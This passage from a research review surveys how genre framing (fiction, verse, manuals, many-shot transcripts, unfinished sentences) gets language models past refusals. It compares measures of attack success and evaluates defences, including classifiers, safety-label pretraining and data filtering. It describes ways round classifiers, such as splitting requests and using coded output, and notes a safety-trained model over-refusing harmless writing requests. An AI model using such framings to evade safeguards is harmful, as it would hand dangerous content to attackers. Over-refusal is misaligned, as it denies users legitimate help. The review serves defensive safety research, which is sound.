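Results on later models are less alarming. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on one set of misuse requests, and up to 25% on another. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), fine-tuning on examples of the attack followed by refusals substantially reduced α, which Anil and colleagues had not managed to do. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed less misalignment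 with 32 or 64 bad examples than with eight. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to current models. Franco's test is also inconclusive, because it used short sets of examples, and hundreds could still work where a few fail.

### Manuals, leaked documents and research writing

The evidence on manuals is indirect. The closest genre in the four studies is the encyclopedia article, which is also impersonal and informative. Franco pooled it with five other fixed disguises. Together, the six produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5, out of 46,956 attempts on each model. Even if all of those replies came from the encyclopedia framing, its success rate would be only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

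This is good evidence against one template on two well-defended models. It is weaker evidence about manuals, because an encyclopedia describes a subject while a manual tells the reader what to do. This difference could matter, since endings that introduced a method were among the most effective in the experiments with unfinished sentences.

The closest result for leaked documents is Luo and colleagues' 83.6% for the subgenre of letters and diaries, which also includes memos and chat logs. But these were requests for fiction, and the study did not compare a private memo with a public one, so the result does not show that a document works better because it looks leaked.

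Research writing can also weaken refusals. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates above 93% on seven leading models, including GPT-5.2.

### Why would a genre get past safety training?

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who describe two ways in which safety training fails.

The first is **competing objectives**. Developers train a chat model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a customer might tell the cinema's assistant that he writes subtitles for deaf viewers and needs to check the final scene. Helping him is reasonable but conflicts with the rule about endings.

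The second is **mismatched generalisation**. Base training teaches a model to understand almost every kind of text, but safety training covers far fewer kinds, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. A customer who asks for the ending as a medieval ballad gives no reason to break the rule, but the assistant's training may have covered refusals only in plain prose.

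Verse fits the second explanation, mismatched generalisation, better. The converted poems kept the original requests and added no excuse, yet the share of harmful replies rose by 35 percentage points. The effect of altered speaker labels in many-shot transcripts also fits. Mismatched generalisation predicts that a disguise will stop working once safety training covers it, so the near-total failure of the fixed disguises fits too, if developers have since trained their models on them.

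Stranger text doesn't always work better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. But when Luo and colleagues added verse to fan fiction, the success rate fell from 76.9% to 60.1%. Perhaps verse left less room for the detail that a judge needed to see. If so, it may have got past refusals but left q_D low.

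Competing objectives is the better explanation for persuasion. Franco's persuasive messages gave a reason for the request, such as an appeal to authority or a hypothetical case. Fable 5.1 was especially vulnerable when a professional might plausibly need the material, such as a novelist writing a violent scene or a researcher studying coercion. Across the persuasive and search-based attacks combined, it gave harmful replies to 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation but to none about developing software exploits. An unfamiliar style would not explain such a large difference between subjects.

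Fan fiction could work for either reason. Writing a story is a legitimate task that a helpful model should do, and the style may also be rare in safety training. Luo and colleagues say their results are consistent with gaps in that training but do not demonstrate them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis but says the causes remain poorly understood.

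The cinema could tell the two explanations apart by asking the same question four ways, in prose and in verse, each with and without a good reason for wanting the ending. If the assistant gives in because its objectives compete, the reason should help in both prose and verse. If its safety training does not extend to verse, the ballad should work even without a reason.

### Which recent models resist?

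The three models Franco tested differ much more on persuasion than on other attacks. Franco used both single persuasive messages and a tree search, in which an attacker model proposes several versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. The models often returned nothing, so the table also gives the rate among attempts that got a reply.

| Model | Tree search, all attempts | Tree search, when the model replied | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, when the model replied |
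|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from replying less often. Under persuasion, it was also much less likely to give a harmful answer when it did reply. The newer Fable 5.1 did worse under persuasion, so resistance to framing can decline from one version to the next.

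The size of that decline is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker could account for some of the difference. But a stronger attacker would not easily explain why Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

OpenAI's 2026 documents also report progress, but by subject rather than genre. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes tests with adversarial messages about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the messages in the fixed tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes the high refusal rates in the card more convincing. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

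The gap between the two models may exaggerate the improvement. The attackers in the system card's fixed tests wrote their messages to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for those models was expected. The tests also leave out the extra classifiers that OpenAI runs in its products, and they don't show whether Astra handles a screenplay better than a poem.

An outside evaluation, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), was less favourable to the models of that time. It measured how often their replies were safe. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6% on standard tests and 54.3% under established attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.1% and 41.2%. These overall scores don't separate framing from other techniques, but they show that a model can do well on ordinary harmful requests and much worse on disguised ones.

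### Frames to continue and frames to obey

The studies of fiction and verse on chat models measure how a model responds to a request, which differs from how a base model continues a document. Luo and colleagues asked the models to write a scene, and the poems contained a request. A chat model follows such requests because it was tuned to, but a base model might continue a request for a scene with more requests. An attacker using fiction on a base model would instead write the opening of the story.

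Persuasion depends even more on instruction tuning, because it works by giving the assistant a reason to help. A base model writing an ushers' handbook has no refusal for an argument to overcome. Role-play instructions also depend on instruction tuning, although a base model can take on a role if the prompt presents the character's words directly.

Harmful demonstrations and unfinished sentences have measured effects on both base and chat models. In the experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, harmful demonstrations made base models highly obedient, and long transcripts of such demonstrations worked on the chat models of 2023. Unfinished sentences drew harmful text from the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Both framings leave text for the model to continue, so the model needs little or no ability to follow instructions.

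A customer who pastes the half-finished handbook entry into a chat model without comment relies on the model's tendency to continue a document. Adding a request to complete the entry also makes use of the model's training to follow instructions. This is probably more likely to work, since harmful excerpts affected Gemini 3.1 Pro only when the prompt also told it to continue in their style.

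## How is success measured, and is the output usable?

An attack's success rate can measure how often the model doesn't refuse, how often its reply is harmful, or how often the reply is useful to the attacker. These three rates can differ widely for the same replies. The difference matters most for base models, because a base model that doesn't refuse may just repeat the prompt, write another question or give a confident wrong answer.

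### One set of replies, three success rates

In a hypothetical test, an experimenter pastes the start of a handbook entry for each of 100 thrillers into the cinema's chat window. The model refuses 40 times. Another 20 replies contain no ending because the model repeats the heading or starts on a different film. The remaining 40 replies describe an ending, and a judge counts all of them as harmful, but only 10 of the endings are correct.

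| What the paper measures | How it scores a reply | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Success if it contains no stock refusal phrase | 60% |
| Harmfulness | Success if a judge finds an ending in it | 40% |
| Usefulness | Success if the ending matches the film | 10% |

Three papers could each report their figure as the attack success rate. A fourth could report 17% by dividing the 10 correct endings by the 60 replies that weren't refusals.

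Real replies don't always fit this nesting. When given one kind of unfinished sentence, the Llama 3.1 8B chat model often wrote harmful text and then refused. A model can also respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining why something is dangerous. A model that refuses often may still comply with harmful requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 chat models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata, for example, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

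### Attacks that succeed on paper

An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a chat model past its refusals.) They developed a scoring method, StrongREJECT, in which a judge model decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

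(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply that contains nothing specific or convincing.

To test the method, five people rated 1,361 replies to 17 attacks. The table shows how far several automatic methods were from the human scores on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Automatic method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
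| GPT-4 rating how harmful the reply is | +0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained to spot specified harmful behaviour | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks on GPT-3.5 in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). Attacks that confuse the model score well on such a test because a confused model rarely writes a clear refusal.

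Souly and colleagues then ran 37 attacks on three chat models and found that most produced poor answers. To test whether the attacks themselves made the models less capable, they applied them to Dolphin, a model with its safety tuning removed, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that best avoided refusals tended to reduce performance the most. This is good evidence that some attacks reduce ability, but the size of the relationship is less certain because the researchers detected refusals by searching for refusal phrases. An attack that confused a model so much that it didn't produce those phrases would also count as avoiding refusal.

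### What the Jailbreak Tax study found

Judging whether a harmful answer is correct takes expertise, and there is usually no unrestricted model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making chat models refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions. They used either an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's text at the start of the context) or fine-tuning.

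They also reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that a model's safety training would make it refuse. The odd wording might itself cause mistakes, so they made a second version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that an attack destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the accuracy of the unrestricted model, and J is the accuracy under attack, counting only the questions the model answers. In the cinema example, J is 10 out of 60, or 17%. If the unrestricted model could name 80% of the endings, the tax would be 79%.

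The main results are for Llama 3.1 70B, with the refusals coming from the system prompt.

| Type of attack | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| An opposing instruction in the system prompt | No loss |
| Fine-tuning that undoes the refusals | Little loss |
| A long transcript of examples (many-shot) | Little loss, but it drew answers to under 20% of the biology questions |
| A string of characters found by automated search (GCG) | Far less loss on school maths than the tree search, at a similar success rate |
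| Translation into another language | In the worst case, over 40% lost on the hardest maths |
| Tree search by an attacker model (TAP) | Over 40% lost on the hardest maths, and more on school maths |
| Repeated rewriting by an attacker model (PAIR) | Up to 91% lost on school maths, and over 80% on the hardest |

A 91% loss of accuracy takes the model from about 94% correct to about 8%. Some of that loss may come from rewriting that changed the question. The researchers also ran a version of PAIR that told the attacker model not to change the question. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because of its own safety training, PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%.

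An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. The many-shot attack is the most relevant to framing because it gives the model a document to continue, and it left accuracy largely intact. PAIR greatly reduced accuracy. It can use fictional scenarios, but it mixes them with role-play and emotional manipulation, so the loss can't be attributed to the fictional scenarios.

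Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from using a larger Llama model, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own models on harmless science questions under 28 attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Attacks without a cipher, such as role-play, reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model more capable than Haiku. The researchers kept the best of ten ways of asking for each attack, which makes the losses smaller, but a determined attacker would also try several. The 2025 figures are therefore probably too high for today's leading chat models.

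### Errors of automatic judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on three small chat models in three ways. The rates below combine results from 50 requests to each model.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Judge model with StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
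| Science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Twenty harmful demonstrations | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| The request alone | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

For one of the models, 31 of the 50 translation replies selected for scoring only translated the request back into English. The science-fiction row allows a cleaner comparison, because the models gave one reply per request and all three methods scored the same replies. The classifier rejected every story, while the judge model accepted more than a third. Without human labels, it isn't clear which was more accurate.

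*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) had human labels. One of its two datasets contained 330 replies, none of them a refusal, and people counted only 73 as successful attacks. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a rate of 100% instead of 22%. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark had a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the successes it reported were false. The published percentages imply that it marked 85 replies as successes, of which 55 were correct, and missed 18 others. Its overall rate of 26% was close to the human figure only because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, which might not happen in a different genre.

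Judges can also label incoherent output as harmful, a particular risk with base models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a chat model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered many safety questions with a single letter, and the safety classifier Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), judge models were less reliable on financial advice than on overt harm such as violence.

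### Stories, poems and manuals

Fiction makes harmful content harder for some judges to detect. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model retell 100 replies as stories, half of them harmful. People gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but the HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% as stories. Two of the other three judges also missed more, while Llama Guard missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. Success rates for fiction could therefore be too low when a classifier like HarmBench's scores the output.

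The reported success rates could also be too high as a measure of usable output. This is an inference, because none of these studies checked the accuracy of information given inside a story or poem. The ending of a story or ballad needs to be plausible but need not be true, so the model may invent it. A judge that rewards convincing writing may then accept the invention, especially on a subject it knows little about. The small losses from role-play in Zhu and colleagues' tests don't settle this, because those models still had to answer a multiple-choice question rather than work facts into a plot.

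The likely problem with manuals is false precision. A manual normally gives quantities, times and settings, so a model continuing one will tend to supply them whether or not it has reliable information. Made-up figures could then raise the StrongREJECT rating for specific detail. A list format doesn't seem to be a problem in itself, since all four of Eiras and colleagues' judges did slightly better when the replies were bullet points. A manual frame may also draw more correct detail than a story would, because accurate manuals are common in the training data, though this too is untested.

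The cinema could test it by asking for each film's ending in a plain question, a story, a ballad and a handbook entry, then checking the answers against the film. It could also include films that don't exist to see how readily each genre gets the model to make up an ending.

### Different requests and different numbers of attempts

A success rate can depend on which requests are tested. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, asked for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness could be counted many times. Other sets included a question about cancer symptoms that didn't list the symptoms, and a question about legal marijuana products that GPT-4 answered without any attack. StrongREJECT's own set has 313 requests whose answers people can check. The choice of set can even reverse a result. In the study of fine-tuned models, one version of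 Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Many papers count a request as a success if any one of several replies succeeds, so the success rate rises with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests to the Llama 2 7B chat model. With one reply per request, all three scoring methods gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies per request, the rate was 100% by the phrase search, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the judge model and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. A frame tested with many attempts should therefore be compared with the plain request tested the same number of times.

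### What a fair comparison between base and chat models would need

Base models are very sensitive to format. A two-sentence introduction made Pythia 12B refuse every harmful request. If an experimenter tests each model in a single format, differences in the results may come more from the formats than from the models.

A better approach is to try several ordinary formats on harmless questions, choose the one in which each model answers best, and fix that choice before testing any attack. Both models should then get the same requests, with and without the frame, and the same number of attempts at each. Running both in a shared plain-text format would also help, since the chat template affects refusals.

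Each reply should be classified as a refusal, no answer, a wrong answer or a correct answer. The "no answer" category would keep a base model's repetitions and stray questions from counting as either safe or harmful. People should also check a sample of replies from each model in each genre, because the judge's errors may differ across models and genres. Averaging several qualities into one number can make a polite refusal look dangerous, as the five-part scoring of Wang, Chen and colleagues showed.

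Accuracy needs to be compared with a separate baseline for each model. Suppose the base model gives the correct ending for 60% of films in its best ordinary format, and the chat model does so for 80% when nothing tells it to keep endings secret. If both get 45% correct under the handbook frame, they are equally useful to the attacker, but the frame has lowered the base model's accuracy by a quarter and the chat model's by almost half.

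## What protects a model against framing?

Most defences against framing rely on something the developer controls and the attacker doesn't, such as the start of the prompt or the software that checks each reply. An attacker who downloads the weights and writes the whole context can remove nearly all of these defences. The main exception is leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because a frame can't draw out facts the model never learned and can't work out.

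| Defence | Where it acts | Attacker writes only the user's turn | Attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples, boundaries and system messages | Prompt | Can help, especially in chat models | The attacker leaves them out |
| Training to refuse, or to stop partway | Weights | Can help, even late in a reply | Fine-tuning can undo it |
| Leaving knowledge out of the training data | Weights | Limits what any frame can draw out | Resists long fine-tuning, but the attacker can supply the facts |
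| Classifiers | Around the model | Can block harmful text in any genre | The attacker doesn't run them |
| No raw completions | Around the model | Keeps the assistant's label in place | No effect |

### In the prompt

A developer can add more sample conversations to the prompt that makes a base model act as an assistant. Extra samples improved URIAL's safety scores on fixed requests, but Anthropic's 14 conversations protected no better than a single conversation against live attackers. If the argument about quoted transcripts is right, extra samples also do little against a pasted document.

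For chat models, Luo and colleagues tested a short safety reminder in the system prompt. It cut the success rate of fan fiction from 73.1% to 33.7%, and that of the six earlier framings from 27.8% to 8.0%. They stress that fan fiction's relative advantage grew, so the defence may push attackers towards natural writing styles. But the reminder also lowered the fan-fiction rate by 39 points, about twice the drop for the other framings. Another defence, which runs ten slightly garbled copies of each request and takes a majority vote, takes more compute but only lowered the fan-fiction rate to 47.9%.

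Liu and colleagues tried a more specific system message on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It marked the harmful answers in the user's message as untrusted evidence. The user's message also told the model to continue in the style of those answers, and in half of the tests it falsely presented them as authoritative. The researchers sent the same user message with and without the system message, then measured misalignment on unrelated questions, as in their main experiment.

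| Attack | Subject | Misaligned, no system message | Misaligned, with system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to continue | Finance | 53.3% | 0 of 105 |
| Instruction to continue | Sports | 49.5% | 0 of 105 |
| With false authority | Finance | 40.0% | 0 of 105 |
| With false authority | Sports | 56.2% | 0 of 105 |

A result of 0 in 105 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The message also didn't stop Gemini from using the marked text. When a task required a code that appeared only in that text, Gemini found it in all 64 cases. Without a system message, one attack reduced that number to 15 of 64.

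In another version, tags around the harmful answers marked them as untrusted. With the tags but no system message, the plain instruction to continue still produced 47.6% and 49.5% misaligned replies, while the attack with false authority produced only 16.2% and 13.3%. The tags alone therefore seem to weaken a claim of authority much more than a plain instruction to continue. Adding a system message about the tags brought all four rates to zero.

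Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to the defence or develop over several turns. Their message changed both the apparent source of the text and the priority of the instructions, so either could explain the result. They tested one chat model and measured bad advice on unrelated questions, not the completion of a harmful document. Finding a code is also a narrow test of usefulness, since a message against continuing pasted text might still stop a customer from getting help with her own unfinished story.

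The same message would probably be less effective on a base model, which hasn't been trained to prioritize system messages. It processes both the message and the tags as ordinary text, and a user could type a closing tag and start a new document after it.

### Training a model to stop partway

Qi and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse even after the first few words of a reply by fine-tuning it on harmful answers that break off into refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a way to start this kind of training during pretraining.

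The researchers split each training document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment as safe or unsafe, and the researchers insert the label right after the segment. They end the document after an unsafe label. The model learns to predict the labels along with the rest of the text, so when it generates text, it regularly labels what it has just written and stops if the label is unsafe.

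This training cut a base model's attack success rate on unfinished harmful sentences from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a variant that also adds a short hint linking each segment to the next. The result is relevant to framing because those sentences include no assistant who could refuse. But the starting rate depends heavily on the set-up. On the same kind of test, Maini and colleagues report 44% for their own standard base model of the same size, and 11% after their safety training.

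The labels didn't survive ordinary chat tuning. The test measured how often the tuned model complied when its reply was prefilled with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer.

| Labels in pretraining | Labels in chat tuning | Replies that complied |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Chat tuning provided most of the benefit, but pretraining more than halved the remaining rate. The tuning data apparently also included some broken-off answers like those of Qi and colleagues. If so, such examples protected the model much less here than they protected Llama 2.

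Regular checks should work well against document frames because the checks occur in every genre. If the cinema's model had learned to treat spoilers as unsafe, it might give the film's running time, start describing the final scene, label that segment unsafe and stop. The customer would still see the start of the description unless the software held back each segment until the model had labelled it.

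The protection depends on the developer controlling both fine-tuning and generation. The developer can mix some of the original training examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and begin each reply with the marker that prompts a safety label. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anyone with the model's weights could also stop it from generating the labels.

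A developer can also change how a model writes AI characters by adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that this complements later tuning and has only a marginal effect on general ability. It might make an assistant created by a prompt more reliable, but it may not help with documents that have no AI character, such as an ushers' handbook.

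### Removing knowledge instead of teaching refusal

A model that has learned to refuse still has the information, so a frame that avoids the refusal can bring it out. If the model never learned the information, it has to guess the details, whatever the genre.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few dozen steps.

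Maini and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tuned their models for chat, fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
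| The same, plus articles that explain the ethics | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But their test measured compliance, while O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular knowledge. The two results are compatible, because a filtered model could comply more often and still give worse instructions. For example, if the cinema removed every plot summary from the training data, its model might still describe an ending but get it wrong.

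Filtering also did not stop the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from using dangerous information that appeared in the context, for example from a search tool. An attacker can therefore get around the filter by pasting in a technical source, but must find the source first.

The other weakness of filtering is that a model may infer the removed information from the text that remains. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this with training text that links made-up drugs to their effects. The researchers removed statements that start from a harmful effect and name a drug that causes it, but kept ordinary warnings about side effects. A small model trained on the remaining text still answered 30.6% of harmful questions after a prefill. Removing the warnings as well brought this close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

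Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that appear in few places. It does little to prevent abuse or manipulation, which a model can produce from ordinary knowledge of language and people. For open models, *Deep Ignorance* suggests combining filtering with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

### Classifiers and limits on access

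A classifier outside the model can block a request or a reply. It doesn't continue the document, so a frame can't make it adopt another persona. Luo and colleagues favour checking outputs as well as inputs, because a harmful request for fan fiction can look much like an ordinary one until the model answers it.

Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. An attacker could split a request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language. For example, a customer might tell the cinema's assistant to refer to each suspect as a dish, such as soup. A classifier that received only the reply would lack the instruction needed to interpret it.

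Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Because the loss varied, the researchers worried that attackers might find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

One solution was to check the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Researchers paid people to attack three versions of the system and counted the high-risk attacks. An attack was high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

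| What the classifiers check | Attempts | High-risk attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies separately | 695,000 | 13 |
| Replies together with their prompts | 226,000 | 2 |
| The same, after a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 |

Two successful attacks in 226,000 attempts is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since the old rate would have produced only about four. The two newer versions together had seven, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. This comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the questions and the rewards for the third version. Experts outside the paid programme also broke that version on all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

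The final system first screens every exchange with a probe that reads the model's activations, which takes very little compute. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger check that combines a probe with a separate classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first system.

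The system flags only one in 2,000 exchanges, but those flags may fall mostly on a small group of users. If 1% of traffic concerned chemistry or biology and all the flags fell there, the system would flag 5% of those exchanges. The overall rate of 0.05% also isn't a false alarm rate, because some flags are presumably correct.

These are a company's tests of its own system. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they don't compare genres. A classifier can in principle judge any genre, but the HarmBench classifier missed far more harmful replies after Eiras and colleagues had them retold as stories. A developer would need to train and test the classifier on stories and manuals as well as on direct answers.

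Classifiers and prompts protect a model only if users cannot bypass them. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's web page about the filtering study, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only where the developer monitors access.

A company that hosts a model can refuse to offer raw completions or prefills. An attacker then can't leave out the developer's instructions or the assistant's label, but can still paste in an unfinished document, such as half a handbook. A less restrictive option would be to allow raw completions but run classifiers on them, since classifiers can check text that doesn't include an assistant. Neither measure seems to have been tested against framing.

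### What legitimate users lose

Training a model to treat a whole style as unsafe would block a great deal of legitimate writing, most clearly in fiction. Luo and colleagues used fan-fiction subgenres that each contain millions of stories, nearly all written for ordinary reasons. They recommend training on both harmful and harmless requests within each style, which is harder because the two can look so similar.

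Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* criticises SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, for refusing to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style and to help with an advertisement for nappies. On a set of everyday instructions, SafeLM scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for a standard model and 96.0% for the model trained with safety labels. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored about 13%, less than half the standard model's score.

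Maini and colleagues had found no such drawback on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although their introduction mentions a modest one. The two teams also used different data for chat tuning, which could explain part of the gap in following instructions. SafeLM's answers beat a reference model's in 38% of comparisons, up from 23% for the standard model. The refusals are real, but it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from safety pretraining.

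Rewriting historical material may also remove useful details. Maini and colleagues rewrite disturbing text instead of deleting it, so that a model still learns about events such as the Holocaust. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation between a parent and child. The original caption gives the city and the year, but the opening of the rewritten version says only that the picture is from a long time ago. A historian would want those details, and a model trained on enough rewritten sources might not learn them.

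O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering caused no loss of unrelated abilities, but it might still make the model less useful to biologists whose research is close to the filtered subjects. None of these studies gives a separate rate of false refusals for history or research.

### Should developers release base checkpoints?

A base checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from before chat tuning. Most published arguments concern open weights in general, but the case against release applies strongly to base checkpoints. Many governments worry that developers can't recall a model after releasing it, according to the University of Oxford (2025). An attacker with a base checkpoint may not need to remove safety training before writing the first line of a manual.

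However, *Deep Ignorance* lists transparency, open research and decentralised access among the benefits of open weights. O'Brien also argues that open models are useful to outside safety researchers, who can study them and use them for AI labour if access to commercial models becomes scarce. Without open base checkpoints, Kissane and colleagues couldn't have discovered that base models refuse, and nobody outside the companies that train the models could check what chat tuning changes.

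Withholding the base checkpoint achieves little if the developer releases the chat model's weights, because an attacker can often remove that model's refusals with little effort, as Qi and colleagues did with a very short fine-tuning run. Withholding then adds only a small obstacle for attackers, and it prevents researchers from comparing the two models. The case for withholding is much stronger if the developer releases no other weights, because the base checkpoint would then be the only copy attackers could run without supervision.

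Filtering training data offers a partial compromise. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the filtering study, said in the University of Oxford's announcement that it can help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI". Researchers could study framing on a filtered base checkpoint with less risk of eliciting dangerous biological information. Filtering would offer much less protection against propaganda or harassment, and developers have to decide what to filter before training begins.
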